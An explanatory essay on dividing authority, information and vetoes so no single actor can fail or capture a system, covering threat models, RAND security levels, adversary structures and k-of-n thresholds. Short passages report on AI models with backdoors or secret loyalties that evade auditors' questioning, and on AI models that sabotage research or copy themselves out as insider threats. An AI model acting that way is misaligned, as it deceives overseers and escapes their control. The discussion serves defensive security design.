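# Distributing authority, information and veto rights so that no single actor can fail or capture a system

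## Authority, information, vetoes and single points of failure

Distributing authority, information and veto rights means dividing the power to decide, the knowledge needed to decide well, and the power to block among several people, bodies or machines. The aim is that no one of them can bring the system down or take it over. For example, constitutions give courts and legislatures separate powers, cryptographers split a key among several holders, and companies require two signatures on large payments. How well a division works depends on what it has to withstand. Designers set this out in a threat model, where they specify what they are protecting and from whom.

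A *node* is any person, body, machine or supplier on which a decision or its execution depends. The definition is deliberately broad because people tend to count the officials and forget the firm that runs the computers. A supplier with no substitute is a node even if it has no vote. CMS, the US agency that administers Medicare and Medicaid, advises extra scrutiny of high-impact systems for both single points of failure and dependence on a single vendor.

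### Who can act, who can block and who knows

*Authority* is the power to make something happen. It may rest on recognition, as with a minister's signature, or on a machine that enforces it, as with a vault's combination lock. A *veto* is the power to prevent an action that others want, but not to bring one about. Montesquieu drew the same distinction, between a "power of resolving" and a "power of rejecting", in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of his *Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He added that a veto holder who approves an action is only declaring that he does not intend to use his veto this time.

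*Information* here means the knowledge a node needs to use authority or a veto well. It is independent of both powers, so a person may hold a veto without knowing enough to use it well, or have the knowledge but no power to act.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a well-documented case in which authority, information and veto rights all failed in one evening. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that temperatures would fall far below freezing overnight. They feared that cold would slow the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, and the company recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature in its flight experience. That recommendation was close to a veto. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident,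 a senior NASA engineer on the call said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

However, the near-veto belonged to the company's managers. During a break in the call, one of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who had argued hardest against launching, testified that he "was never asked nor polled". The NASA officials with authority to launch did not know about the argument because a project manager had decided not to report it to superiors. The Commission, judging with hindsight, thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched had they known all the facts.

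An earlier safeguard had also failed. After seal damage on a 1985 flight, the booster project manager placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. He alone could both impose and lift the constraint, and the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about either the constraint or the waivers.

### A single point of failure for what?

A system can fail through *paralysis*, when it cannot do what it should do, or through *wrongful action*, when it does what it should never do. A *single point of failure* for either is one node whose fault, absence or corruption is enough to cause it. The usual definition in computing, given in TechTarget's *single point of failure (SPOF)*, is one fault that can make an entire system stop, which covers only paralysis.

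Whether a part is a single point of failure depends on the loss in question. NASA's own classification specified that loss. From December 1982, NASA listed the booster O-rings as "Criticality 1", which meant a failure point without back-up that could cause the loss of lives or the vehicle.

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of academic cryptographers, held an election on Helios, an electronic voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held a portion of the key, and decrypting the tally required all three. According to the association's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, this ensured that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. Then one trustee irretrievably lost his portion, so nobody could read the result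 and the association had to nullify the election (Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

That trustee could not have wrongfully opened a single ballot, even with one colleague's help, but he could paralyze the system on his own. Whether he was a single point of failure therefore depends on whether the failure in question is wrongful action or paralysis.

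### Technical and political failure

Wrongful action and paralysis are outcomes, and their causes can be technical or political. A *technical failure* results from error, breakdown, loss or intrusion, as with the missing key. A *political failure* results from capture, usurpation or deadlock among the people who hold authority. A node is captured when it comes under the control of the interest it exists to check.

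Montesquieu's example of political failure is the tribunes of Rome, magistrates who could annul what others had resolved. They could veto both legislation and the daily work of carrying out the laws, and he thought they did enormous harm by using this power, even though it was theirs to use. He saw the same danger in assemblies whose deputies must wait for new instructions on every matter, since "the caprice of a single person" could then stop the government when it needed to act quickly.

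An accident and a deliberate act can produce the same outcome, and it may be hard for outsiders to tell which occurred. The IACR called its trustee's loss of a key an honest mistake, but under a rule that requires every key, a trustee who wanted to void an election could do so by claiming the same mistake.

Engineers are much more familiar with technical single points of failure. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), observes that they understand a cut cable, a power outage or a failed server well, and usually manage the risk by spreading a function across several components. He calls the problem of a gatekeeper controlling a core Internet function "qualitatively different". Adding components doesn't solve that problem if the same few actors control them all.

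Protecting a system against loss often makes it easier to capture, and vice versa. If a designer guards against loss by making spare copies of a key or letting more people act alone, there are more keys to steal and more people to bribe. Requiring more people to agree guards against capture, but any of them can lose a key, fall ill or hold out for a favour. The IACR faced both problems within weeks. To prevent collusion, it had required all three trustees' keys to decrypt an election result, so it had to rerun the election when one key was lost. For the rerun, Graham Turner of the news site Digit reported, it required only two of the three keys. One trustee can now lose a key without harm, but two can decrypt without the third, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

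The association also promised clearer written procedures for its trustees, which should make losses rarer without making collusion easier. The lower threshold seems a sensible trade-off for a learned society, which can hold its election again. It would be less sensible if two colluding trustees could do something that a rerun couldn't repair.

### Five officers and a release that nobody can undo

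Suppose that five officers, A to E, decide whether to release the weights of a dangerous AI model. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model can do. Once they are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. One minister appoints A, B and C, a court appoints D, and the legislature appoints E.

Under the first rule, *any one may release*, every officer has full authority and nobody has a veto. Paralysis is nearly impossible, because one officer can act even if the other four are out of reach. But wrongful release takes only one officer who is corrupt or under threat, or one thief with an officer's password. Even if all five are honest and four think release is reckless, the one sincere optimist can still release. Each officer is therefore a single point of failure for wrongful action, and appointing a sixth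 would add another.

Now suppose *all must agree*, so that every officer has a veto. The thief with one password cannot release anything, and a minister who controls A, B and C still needs D and E. But each officer is now a single point of failure for paralysis. Any of them can stop every release by losing a credential, or by refusing to sign until the legislature raises their budget.

If the officers cannot agree, the weights stay where they are, which may usually do no harm. It would do harm if, say, a comparable model had already leaked and outside researchers needed these weights to build defences against it. The reason to require unanimity is that a wrongful release can never be undone, whereas officers who wrongly hold back can still release the weights next week. This reasoning does not support requiring all five to agree before anyone switches off a malfunctioning copy, because there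 the delay itself does the damage.

Under either rule, the minister's three seats give him almost no more power than one seat would. If any one officer may release, he needs only one loyal officer. If all five must agree, one loyal officer can block a release, but three can't approve one. His majority is decisive only under thresholds in between, such as any three of the five.

Neither rule controls what the officers know or who else can access the weights. If all five officers rely on one analyst's summary of the model's dangers, a false summary can lead all five to approve release honestly. The analyst is then a single point of failure for wrongful release, even when the officers must be unanimous. So is an administrator who can copy the files without asking anyone, because the unanimity rule binds the administrator only if a machine enforces it. The system therefore has at least seven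 nodes, counting the five officers, the analyst and the administrator.

### Distribution, redundancy and decentralisation

People use *distribution*, *redundancy* and *decentralisation* almost interchangeably, and the five officers show why that causes trouble. Distribution means that several nodes share a power, redundancy means that several nodes can each do the job, and decentralisation means that the nodes have no common superior.

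Electropedia's *redundancy* (2014), an entry in the standard electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the term as the provision of alternative elements, identical or diverse, any one of which can perform the function whatever the state of the others. The five officers meet that definition if any one of them may release, but not if all must agree, because then nobody can stand in for anybody else. The IACR's three trustees had no redundancy for the same reason.

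Whether a system is decentralised depends on who controls its nodes. In *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy*, Troncoso, Isaakidis and colleagues (2017) define a distributed system as one whose components coordinate by passing messages, possibly under a single authority. A decentralised system is a distributed one in which multiple authorities control different components and none is fully trusted by all the others. They therefore treat the connections between nodes separately from the power relations, since the two need not match. *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture* (2023) likewise notes that a distributed system may still have centralised authority. *SoK* (2018), a paper on digital ledgers and voting, uses the term "political centralisation" for cases where one central authority makes the decisions even though the technology is distributed.

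Montesquieu found the same problem in Venice. The republic had separate bodies for making laws, executing them and judging, but it filled all of them with magistrates from one class, which in his view made them "almost one and the same power". Officers A, B and C similarly have three votes but share one minister.

However, "no common superior" is ambiguous, because a node can have different superiors in different respects. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, argue that computer science has no universally accepted definition of decentralisation. In federated learning, one of their examples, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server that combines them. Every device depends on that server, but many writers call the system decentralised because the data stay on the devices. Szeląg and colleagues propose requiring anyone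 who uses the term to declare an "anchor", such as ownership or authority, and then to count the centres relative to that anchor.

If the anchor is appointment, the method gives three centres for the officers: the minister, the court and the legislature. If the anchor is pay and one ministry pays all five salaries, it gives one. Both answers are correct, so a claim that the panel "is decentralised" is incomplete unless it names the anchor. The count also doesn't show how evenly power is divided among the centres, and here one of the three fills three of the five seats.

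Having no common superior also has a drawback. Troncoso and colleagues point out that security can be fairly simple when a single trusted authority manages every component, because that authority can vouch for them. In a decentralised system, any component may be an adversary, and no one has authority over the others to certify or exclude it. If the minister had appointed all five officers, he could perhaps dismiss a corrupt one the same afternoon. Because the appointments are separate, a corrupt E stays until the legislature acts.

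## What a declared threat model contains

Whether separate appointments are worth that delay depends on who is likely to corrupt an officer. If the main danger is a minister who wants the weights released, separate appointments are the chief protection. If the danger is a foreign intelligence service that recruits officials one at a time, quick dismissal by a single superior may be worth more. Schneier (1999) made the general point in *Attack Trees* that the word "security" has no meaning until one knows the answers to "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

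In a usable threat model, the designers write down what they are protecting, which outcomes count as failure, who the adversaries are, what resources and access those adversaries have, and which nodes the adversaries can corrupt together. The designers also write down what they assume is safe, what they have left out, and what would make them revise the model. People in security use "threat" both for a harmful action and for the actor behind it, as Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* points out, so it helps to reserve "adversary" for the actor.

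### From assets to revision triggers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft on how AI companies could protect their models from the most capable states, lists four kinds of asset: the most capable models, the research and software that would let someone build comparable ones, the models' inputs, and their outputs. It includes inputs and outputs because an adversary could poison the inputs or use the outputs to train an imitation. For the five officers, the list should include the weights, which are the obvious asset, as well as the officers' credentials and the accuracy of the analyst's summary.

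The choice of which assets to protect affects even how buildings are constructed. Thiergart and colleagues use the US government's construction rules for secure facilities, and the rules a company needs depend on whether it is guarding only against the theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

They define failures using the three standard goals of information security. *Confidentiality* means that no unauthorised person reads the asset, *integrity* means that nobody secretly alters it, and *availability* means that its owners can use it when they need it. A breach of confidentiality is a wrongful action, and a loss of availability is paralysis. A loss of integrity can cause either, depending on what the intruder changed. These goals are too general to test, so the designers of the officers' system might write failures that anyone with the logs can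 check, such as "the weights leave the building without the required approvals" and "the panel reaches no decision within two days of an emergency request".

An adversary's access matters separately from its money. Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, needed no budget to deny the city administrative control over parts of the network, because he already had legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites his case and treats authorised access as the first mark of an insider. It also stresses that insiders can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". A threat model that lists only people with bad intentions therefore misses the employee who leaks a file by mistake.

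Assumptions are claims that the design relies on without defending them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) assumed that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Size matters if, for example, a company physically limits the connection out of its vault to one megabit per second. A thief would then need about 93 days to send out one terabyte, but only about 22 hours to send out a ten-gigabyte model. If small models become dangerous enough to protect, guards relying on that limit would have less than a day to stop a theft.

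An exclusion is different, because the designers leave out a threat that they accept may well happen. The second of RAND's five security levels excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Thiergart and colleagues name AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct insider threat, but leave specific measures against them to later revisions. They argue that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such models. Stating these gaps is useful, but somebody still has to deal with them, so if the officers' designers exclude an armed raid on the data centre, they should say who guards it.

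Finally, a threat model goes out of date, sometimes even when adversaries do nothing new. Pistillo and colleagues observe that most official definitions of insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel". Since officials wrote those definitions, the US Department of War has put AI models on classified networks, so the definitions no longer cover every insider. A trigger such as "revise this when anything other than a vetted employee gets authorised access" would have prompted a revision. Pistillo and colleagues caution that misbehaviour in controlled tests doesn't necessarily predict behaviour after deployment, but the trigger would be sensible even if the models behaved well. For the officers, the triggers might include a new appointment, a new supplier or a change in who pays the salaries.

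### Absent, mistaken, leaking, coerced and deceptive nodes

To say that an adversary can "corrupt" an officer leaves open what the officer then does, and different faults need different protection.

An *absent* node does nothing. The IACR trustee who lost his key was absent in this sense, however willing he was to help, and a spare key-holder would have solved the problem. A *mistaken* node acts in good faith on a false belief. A spare helps in this case only if it relies on different evidence, whereas the five officers all relied on the same analyst.

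A *leaking* node follows every rule while an adversary reads the information it holds. For example, Officer B votes honestly, but an assistant photographs his files. Cryptographers call this passive corruption. It leaves no trace in the votes, so the main protection is to give B less information.

A node is *coerced* when a threat makes the officer in that role act against her wishes. Unlike a bribed officer, a coerced one wants the plot to fail, so designers can give her a way to resist, such as a duress code that appears to approve the release but raises an alarm. A secret ballot also helps, because the coercer can't check how she voted. But it also means that an officer who votes for a reckless release can't be held accountable for it.

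An *actively deceptive* or *Byzantine* node does whatever serves the adversary, and may behave perfectly for years if that helps. Officer D, for example, might tell A that E has already approved, and tell E that A has. The term "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack. Since a Byzantine node may also fall silent, leak or fake an honest error, a system that withstands two Byzantine nodes also withstands two nodes with any of the milder faults.

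That protection requires a lot of resources, and it may be excessive if most officers are more likely to leak than to lie. Cryptographers therefore also study mixed adversaries, who fully control some participants and only see the information that others hold. *MPC vs. SFE*, by Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues, covers such cases in a single model. The designers of the officers' system could likewise assume that three officers might leak but only one would lie.

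AI models can also be deceptive nodes. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, distinguishes biased models, models with a backdoor that a trigger phrase activates, and models with a secret loyalty, which work for an attacker without any trigger. The report considers bias the least worrying because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. Secret loyalties may be much harder to find. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment by Lamerton and Roger, who trained small models to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to tell them from ordinary models. Direct questioning never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form, so a model's answers in an interview are weak evidence that it is honest.

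A threat model also specifies when the adversary can choose its targets. A *static* adversary must choose them in advance, while an *adaptive* one can wait and respond to events. Suppose two officers drawn by lot from a pool of 20 must approve each release, and an adversary can afford two bribes. If it must pay before the draw, it has a 1 in 190 chance of bribing the right pair. If it can wait, it bribes the two officers drawn and succeeds every time. The lottery gives no protection against an adaptive adversary unless the names stay secret until the officers have voted.

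Protecting against an adaptive adversary sometimes adds little complexity. In *Multiparty Computations*, Dziembowski studies how to split a secret among several holders, some of whom may cheat. He shows that wherever this is possible, guarding against an adaptive adversary is about as complex as ordinary secret splitting, which guards only against a static eavesdropper. But another of his results indicates that no similar equivalence holds when the holders must compute something together.

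### Which nodes can one adversary control together?

In cryptography, a threat model can include an *adversary structure*, a concept that Hirt and Maurer introduced in 1997 for multiparty computation. *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* describes such computation as people who don't trust each other computing something together without a trusted intermediary. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* defines the adversary structure as the set of all subsets of the players whose members can cheat together without breaking the system's security.

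A designer of institutions usually starts from the other end. She lists the sets of nodes that one adversary might control at the same time, then asks whether the rule can tolerate every set on the list. For the five officers, P = {A, B, C, D, E}. If the only thing she fears is that whoever appoints officers can control them, the largest sets are {A, B, C} for the minister, {D} for the court and {E} for the legislature. Every subset of a listed set belongs on the list too, because a minister who controls three officers can choose to use only two. Written out, with ∅ for the case where nobody is corrupt:

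Z = { ∅, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C}, {A, B, C}, {D}, {E} }

The list contains 10 of the 32 possible subsets. A rule that lets any three officers approve a release fails because {A, B, C} is on the list.

A simpler threat model would give only a number, such as "at most two officers are corrupt". This allows 16 possible sets of corrupt officers, including {D, E}, which no single appointer controls, but it omits the most dangerous set, the minister's officers {A, B, C}. Raising the limit to three includes that set, but it also increases the total to 26, and the designer has to defend against many combinations she doesn't expect. A numerical limit works well for interchangeable nodes, such as identical servers, but badly for a few officials with known patrons.

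The list's accuracy depends on the designer's judgement about who could control which officers. If a foreign service could bribe any two officers, she would have to add the seven missing pairs, for a total of 17 sets. If she decided that the ministry that pays all five salaries could control all five officers, the list would contain every subset and no voting rule among the five could help. Hirt and Maurer also worked out exactly which structures a joint computation can withstand, but she can't use their mathematics to determine whether an official will defy the ministry that pays him.

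### Four questions, STRIDE and attack trees

The simplest method for filling in a threat model is the set of four questions in Shostack (2024), *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. A team asks what it is building, what could go wrong, how to respond, and whether it did the work well. In the officers' case, the system is a release process with seven nodes. The administrator could copy the weights without asking anyone, so the designers could make the storage system block all copying until the officers have approved. They would then test this by logging in as the administrator and trying to copy the weights without approval. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, the last question is instead whether the job was "good enough", which is probably the better question, since no design removes every threat.

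STRIDE helps with the second question. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published it in an internal Microsoft journal on April 1, 1999, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, which would look like this for the officers:

- **Spoofing:** a thief logs in as officer B.
- **Tampering:** someone edits the analyst's summary before the officers read it.
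- **Repudiation:** officer C denies having approved a release, and no record proves otherwise.
- **Information disclosure:** the weights leak.
- **Denial of service:** an attacker locks the officers out of the voting system.
- **Elevation of privilege:** the administrator gives himself the power to approve.

STRIDE is good at finding technical threats, but it can easily miss political ones. For example, a minister can fill three seats with loyalists who log in under their own names and cast valid votes, without anyone spoofing an identity, tampering with anything or exceeding their powers.

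Attack trees start from the adversary's goal. In Schneier's definition, which the textbook chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) quotes, the goal is the root of the tree and the ways of achieving it are the leaves. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker can take the cheapest. Others need several steps, whose costs add up. With invented prices and a rule that all five officers must agree, a small tree might look like this:

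- Goal: get the weights out
  - Bribe all five officers: 5 × $200,000 = $1,000,000
  - Fool the officers: plant false test results ($100,000) and stop the analyst from checking them ($50,000) = $150,000
  - Bribe the administrator: $80,000

The cheapest attack is to bribe the administrator, which costs $80,000, and adding a sixth officer wouldn't raise that figure. If a machine enforced the officers' approvals, that bribe would no longer work. The cheapest attack would then cost $150,000, and the next thing to protect would be the analyst's evidence.

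The prices also depend on the attacker. A minister who already controls A, B and C has to bribe only two officers, and an administrator who wants to steal the weights himself pays nothing. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* makes the same point about skilled hackers, for whom a time estimate may be more useful than the price of hiring someone. It recommends drawing a tree for each realistic type of attacker.

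### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

Organisations writing their own threat models can mean different things by "a well-funded attacker". To give AI companies and governments a common vocabulary, RAND defined five categories of attackers' *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and five matching *security levels*, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is defined by the category of attacker a system should withstand.

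| Attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Infrastructure and access | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None in place beforehand | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 can likely thwart most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but significant access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
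| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | SL4 can likely thwart most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most |

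To decide which measures each level needs, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to military takeover. The experts helped to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each category of attacker. Defences against an attack are usually required from the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two strongest categories, so the evidence for the upper levels is weaker.

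Each score also applies to a single operation. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds about 64% of the time. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against the same target.

The scale's main weakness for dividing authority is that it ranks adversaries by strength without identifying which sets of nodes each could control together. OC3 includes both a criminal gang and a disgruntled researcher because defending against them takes similar investment. But the gang might steal any officer's password, whereas the researcher may have access to only one system. A designer therefore also needs an adversary structure, which lists those sets of nodes.

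RAND presented its lists of measures as non-binding benchmarks for security teams. At least one AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aligns its security levels with RAND's goals and principles but not with RAND's concrete measures. Two companies could therefore both cite RAND's third level and have quite different defences.

Several groups have since extended the 2024 scheme. The SL5 draft turns the highest level into detailed requirements, starting with those that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the attacker categories and adds five *insight security levels* for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. A researcher can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation, so limits on outgoing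 data don't help much. The new levels supplement the original ones, and a company may reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its know-how.

The 2024 report also covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but an attacker who can plant a backdoor in a model may not need to steal it. IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that secret modification gets too little attention, while confidentiality gets some and market forces already push companies to keep their systems available.

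AI may be making the attacker categories out of date. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. One person with $10,000 and a capable AI system might then manage what RAND expected of ten professionals. The categories would still work as measures of capability, but headcount and budget would become a poor guide to which category an attacker belongs in.

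The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 on this scale, which would leave them exposed to states. This is one commentator's estimate, not an audit. The commentary also mentions a reported breach at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached a restricted model through an outside contractor's access. If the report is right, any threat model for that system should have listed the contractor as a node.

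### Three objections to writing it down

Attackers can learn from a published threat model what the defenders fear and which gaps they have accepted. The standard reply to this concern is a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883 for military ciphers: the system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs eventually leak, and they take much longer to replace than keys, which can be changed in minutes. By the same logic, a rule requiring approval from four of five officers should work even when everyone knows it.

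The principle has limits, however, because people's weaknesses are harder to change than keys. If the threat model includes officer C's gambling debts, nobody can fix that weakness overnight. Some defences also depend on concealment. RAND's SL3 includes honeypots, decoy systems that reveal an intruder, and these stop working once the intruder knows which systems are decoys.

RAND accepts that companies have information they can't responsibly share, but warns that a purely internal process can leave the public dependent on one security team's idiosyncratic view. A reasonable compromise is to publish the assets, the adversaries, the failures and the adversary structure by role, and to show names, personal weaknesses and decoys only to an outside auditor. It is harder to decide whether to publish undefended gaps. Thiergart and colleagues published theirs, admitting, for example, that current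 methods for screening out malicious data are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

Another objection is that the threats that destroy a system are the ones nobody listed. RAND largely accepts the premise. It assumes that some methods of attack are unknown to security experts, and notes that a study of known attacks would underestimate the danger because the most advanced intruders typically go undetected for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that their catalogue of 44 methods is not exhaustive.

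But if an adversary structure includes {A}, the design has to survive the loss of officer A by any method, whether a bribe or a technique nobody has heard of. RAND takes a similar approach from SL3 upwards, where defenders must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, and must therefore maintain two independent layers of security. This covers many unlisted methods, but it doesn't help with an unlisted combination of officers. If one software firm issues the credentials of all five officers, the firm can act as all of them, and a list that stops at {A, B, C} is wrong. The objection is correct here, and designers should demand evidence for every claim that two nodes can't be compromised together.

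The third objection is that an employee who lists the chief executive as an adversary in the threat model may be fired. Existing documents do seem to leave out the most senior leaders. RAND's example of an insider with significant access is a senior member of the research team. Under the SL5 draft, a secure facility is certified by the company's own chief security officer or site manager, who presumably answers to the chief executive. That would be little protection against a leader who used the company's AI systems to seize power.

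One solution is to make the entry automatic. If the rules require every threat model to list each post and everyone its holder can appoint or dismiss, the chief executive appears on the list without anyone having accused him. The minister's {A, B, C} got onto the officers' list in the same way, and would be there however trustworthy he was. Protection for whistleblowers also helps, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it starting at the second of their five levels.

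A leader can also be a risk without intending any harm. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. If a team had been permanently required to ask whose views the model might favour, it could have listed Musk in the threat model without suspecting him of anything. A leader who can rewrite the rules can also remove that requirement, so it should come from someone the leader can't overrule, such as a regulator.

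## Which groups can act and which can block

An adversary structure lists the groups of nodes that one adversary might control. What the adversary can do with such a group depends on the approval rule.

A *winning coalition* is a set of nodes that can bring about an action whatever the other nodes do. A *blocking coalition* is a set of nodes that can prevent the action by refusing to take part, so a single person with a veto is a blocking coalition. If any three of the five officers may release the weights, then A, B and D form a winning coalition. They also form a blocking coalition, because if all three refuse, only two officers remain.

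A group can block exactly when the nodes outside it include no winning coalition, so a designer who knows the winning coalitions can work out the blocking ones.

### Listing the coalitions

Five officers can form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and 16 of these win under a three-of-five rule. Twenty nodes can form more than a million groups, so listing them all is impractical. Cryptographers call the collection of all groups that may recover a secret an *access structure*. *Strongly Multiplicative and 3-Multiplicative Linear Secret Sharing Schemes* (2008) notes that a group in an access structure stays in it when it gains members, whereas a group in an adversary structure, the collection of corruptible groups, stays in it when it loses members. It is therefore often enough to list the smallest winning coalitions and the largest corruptible groups. Under the three-of-five rule, the smallest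 winning coalitions are the ten possible trios.

Suppose that a company makes a large payment only if the treasurer signs, together with either the chair or both of two directors, Ito and Khan. A designer can list the coalitions as follows:

1. Write down every combination that is enough for a payment: {treasurer, chair} and {treasurer, Ito, Khan}.
2. Delete any combination that contains a smaller one. Neither does here, so these are the minimal winning coalitions.
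3. Pick one member from each winning coalition, in every possible way. A group that includes someone from every winning coalition can block, because no winning coalition can then form without it. The picks are {treasurer}, {treasurer, Ito}, {treasurer, Khan}, {chair, treasurer}, {chair, Ito} and {chair, Khan}.
4. Again delete any group that contains a smaller one. The minimal blocking coalitions are {treasurer}, {chair, Ito} and {chair, Khan}.

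Nobody can steal the money alone, but the treasurer can stop every payment by refusing or falling ill. Appointing a deputy treasurer with the same powers would solve this, but it would also raise the number of minimal winning coalitions from two to four, giving a thief more pairs of people to target.

### Minimal cut sets

Safety engineers make the same lists under a different name. They draw a *fault tree*, which starts from a failure, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and branches down into possible causes. Any one of the causes below an OR gate is enough to produce the event above it, while an AND gate requires all of them. A *cut set* is a set of basic faults that together cause the failure, and it is *minimal* if the set would no longer cause the failure with any one fault removed. If a minimal cut set has one member, that fault is a single point of failure.

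Winning and blocking coalitions are the cut sets of two different fault trees. If the failure is a wrongful payment and the basic faults are corrupt signatories, the minimal cut sets are the smallest winning coalitions, {treasurer, chair} and {treasurer, Ito, Khan}. If the failure is paralysis and the basic faults are absent signatories, the minimal cut sets are the smallest blocking coalitions, {treasurer}, {chair, Ito} and {chair, Khan}.

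It is easy to draw only one of these trees and miss the risk that the other would show. When any one of the five officers may release the weights, the smallest cut set for paralysis has five members, but each officer alone is a cut set for wrongful release.

Drawing the tree also helps people look past the formal rule. Even if all five officers must agree to a release, the administrator who can copy the files and the analyst whose summary the officers all rely on can each cause a wrongful release alone, which makes each of them a cut set of size one. The designer should therefore list coalitions by what people can do in practice.

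### The trade-off in a k-of-n rule

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n holders can act, so any n − k + 1 can block. With five officers, the sizes of the smallest group that can act and the smallest group that can block always add up to six. Raising the threshold by one means misuse takes one more officer and obstruction takes one fewer.

To put probabilities on this, suppose that an adversary has a 5% chance of capturing each officer, and that each officer has a 10% chance of failing to approve a release that should go ahead. Suppose also that the officers' faults are independent, and that captured officers approve a wrongful release while honest ones never do. These figures are invented. If each of n officers has a fault with probability p, the chance that at least m of them do is the binomial sum

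P(at least m) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from m to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j officers from n. For a three-of-five rule, wrongful release needs at least three captured officers:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or 0.12%.

Paralysis needs at least three officers who fail to approve:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or 0.86%.

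| Approvals needed (k) | Officers needed to block | Chance of wrongful release | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each failure is. Suppose the panel faces one attempt at wrongful release and one occasion for rightful release each year. Moving from three approvals to four raises the chance of paralysis by about 7.3 percentage points and lowers the chance of wrongful release by about 0.11 points. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is at least 65 times as bad as a missed rightful one, which may well be true for dangerous weights that nobody can recall. Moving from four to five is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is more than roughly 11,000 times as bad, which is much harder to believe.

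The figures for wrongful release depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the same minister controls A, B and C, and has a 5% chance of turning corrupt, the chance of wrongful release under the three-of-five rule is at least 5%, about 40 times the figure in the table. A designer who knows about such connections can change the rule to account for them instead of only adjusting the figure.

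### The two-set condition

Ideally, no adversary on the designer's list could either use the rule or block it. Whether such a rule exists depends on a simple test:

*A rule that no listed adversary can use or block exists if and only if no two sets in the adversary structure together contain every node.*

Suppose that such a rule exists, but that two listed sets, S and T, together contain every node. S can't block, so the nodes outside S can win. All of those nodes are in T, and a winning coalition still wins when it gains members, so T can win. But T is on the list, and no listed set can win under the rule, so the two assumptions contradict each other.

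For the other direction, suppose that no two listed sets contain every node. Let a group win exactly when it isn't on the list. This is a coherent rule, because a group that isn't on the list can't get onto it by gaining members. No listed set S can win, by definition. Nor can S block. The nodes outside S can't be on the list, since they and S together contain every node, so they can win without S. ∎

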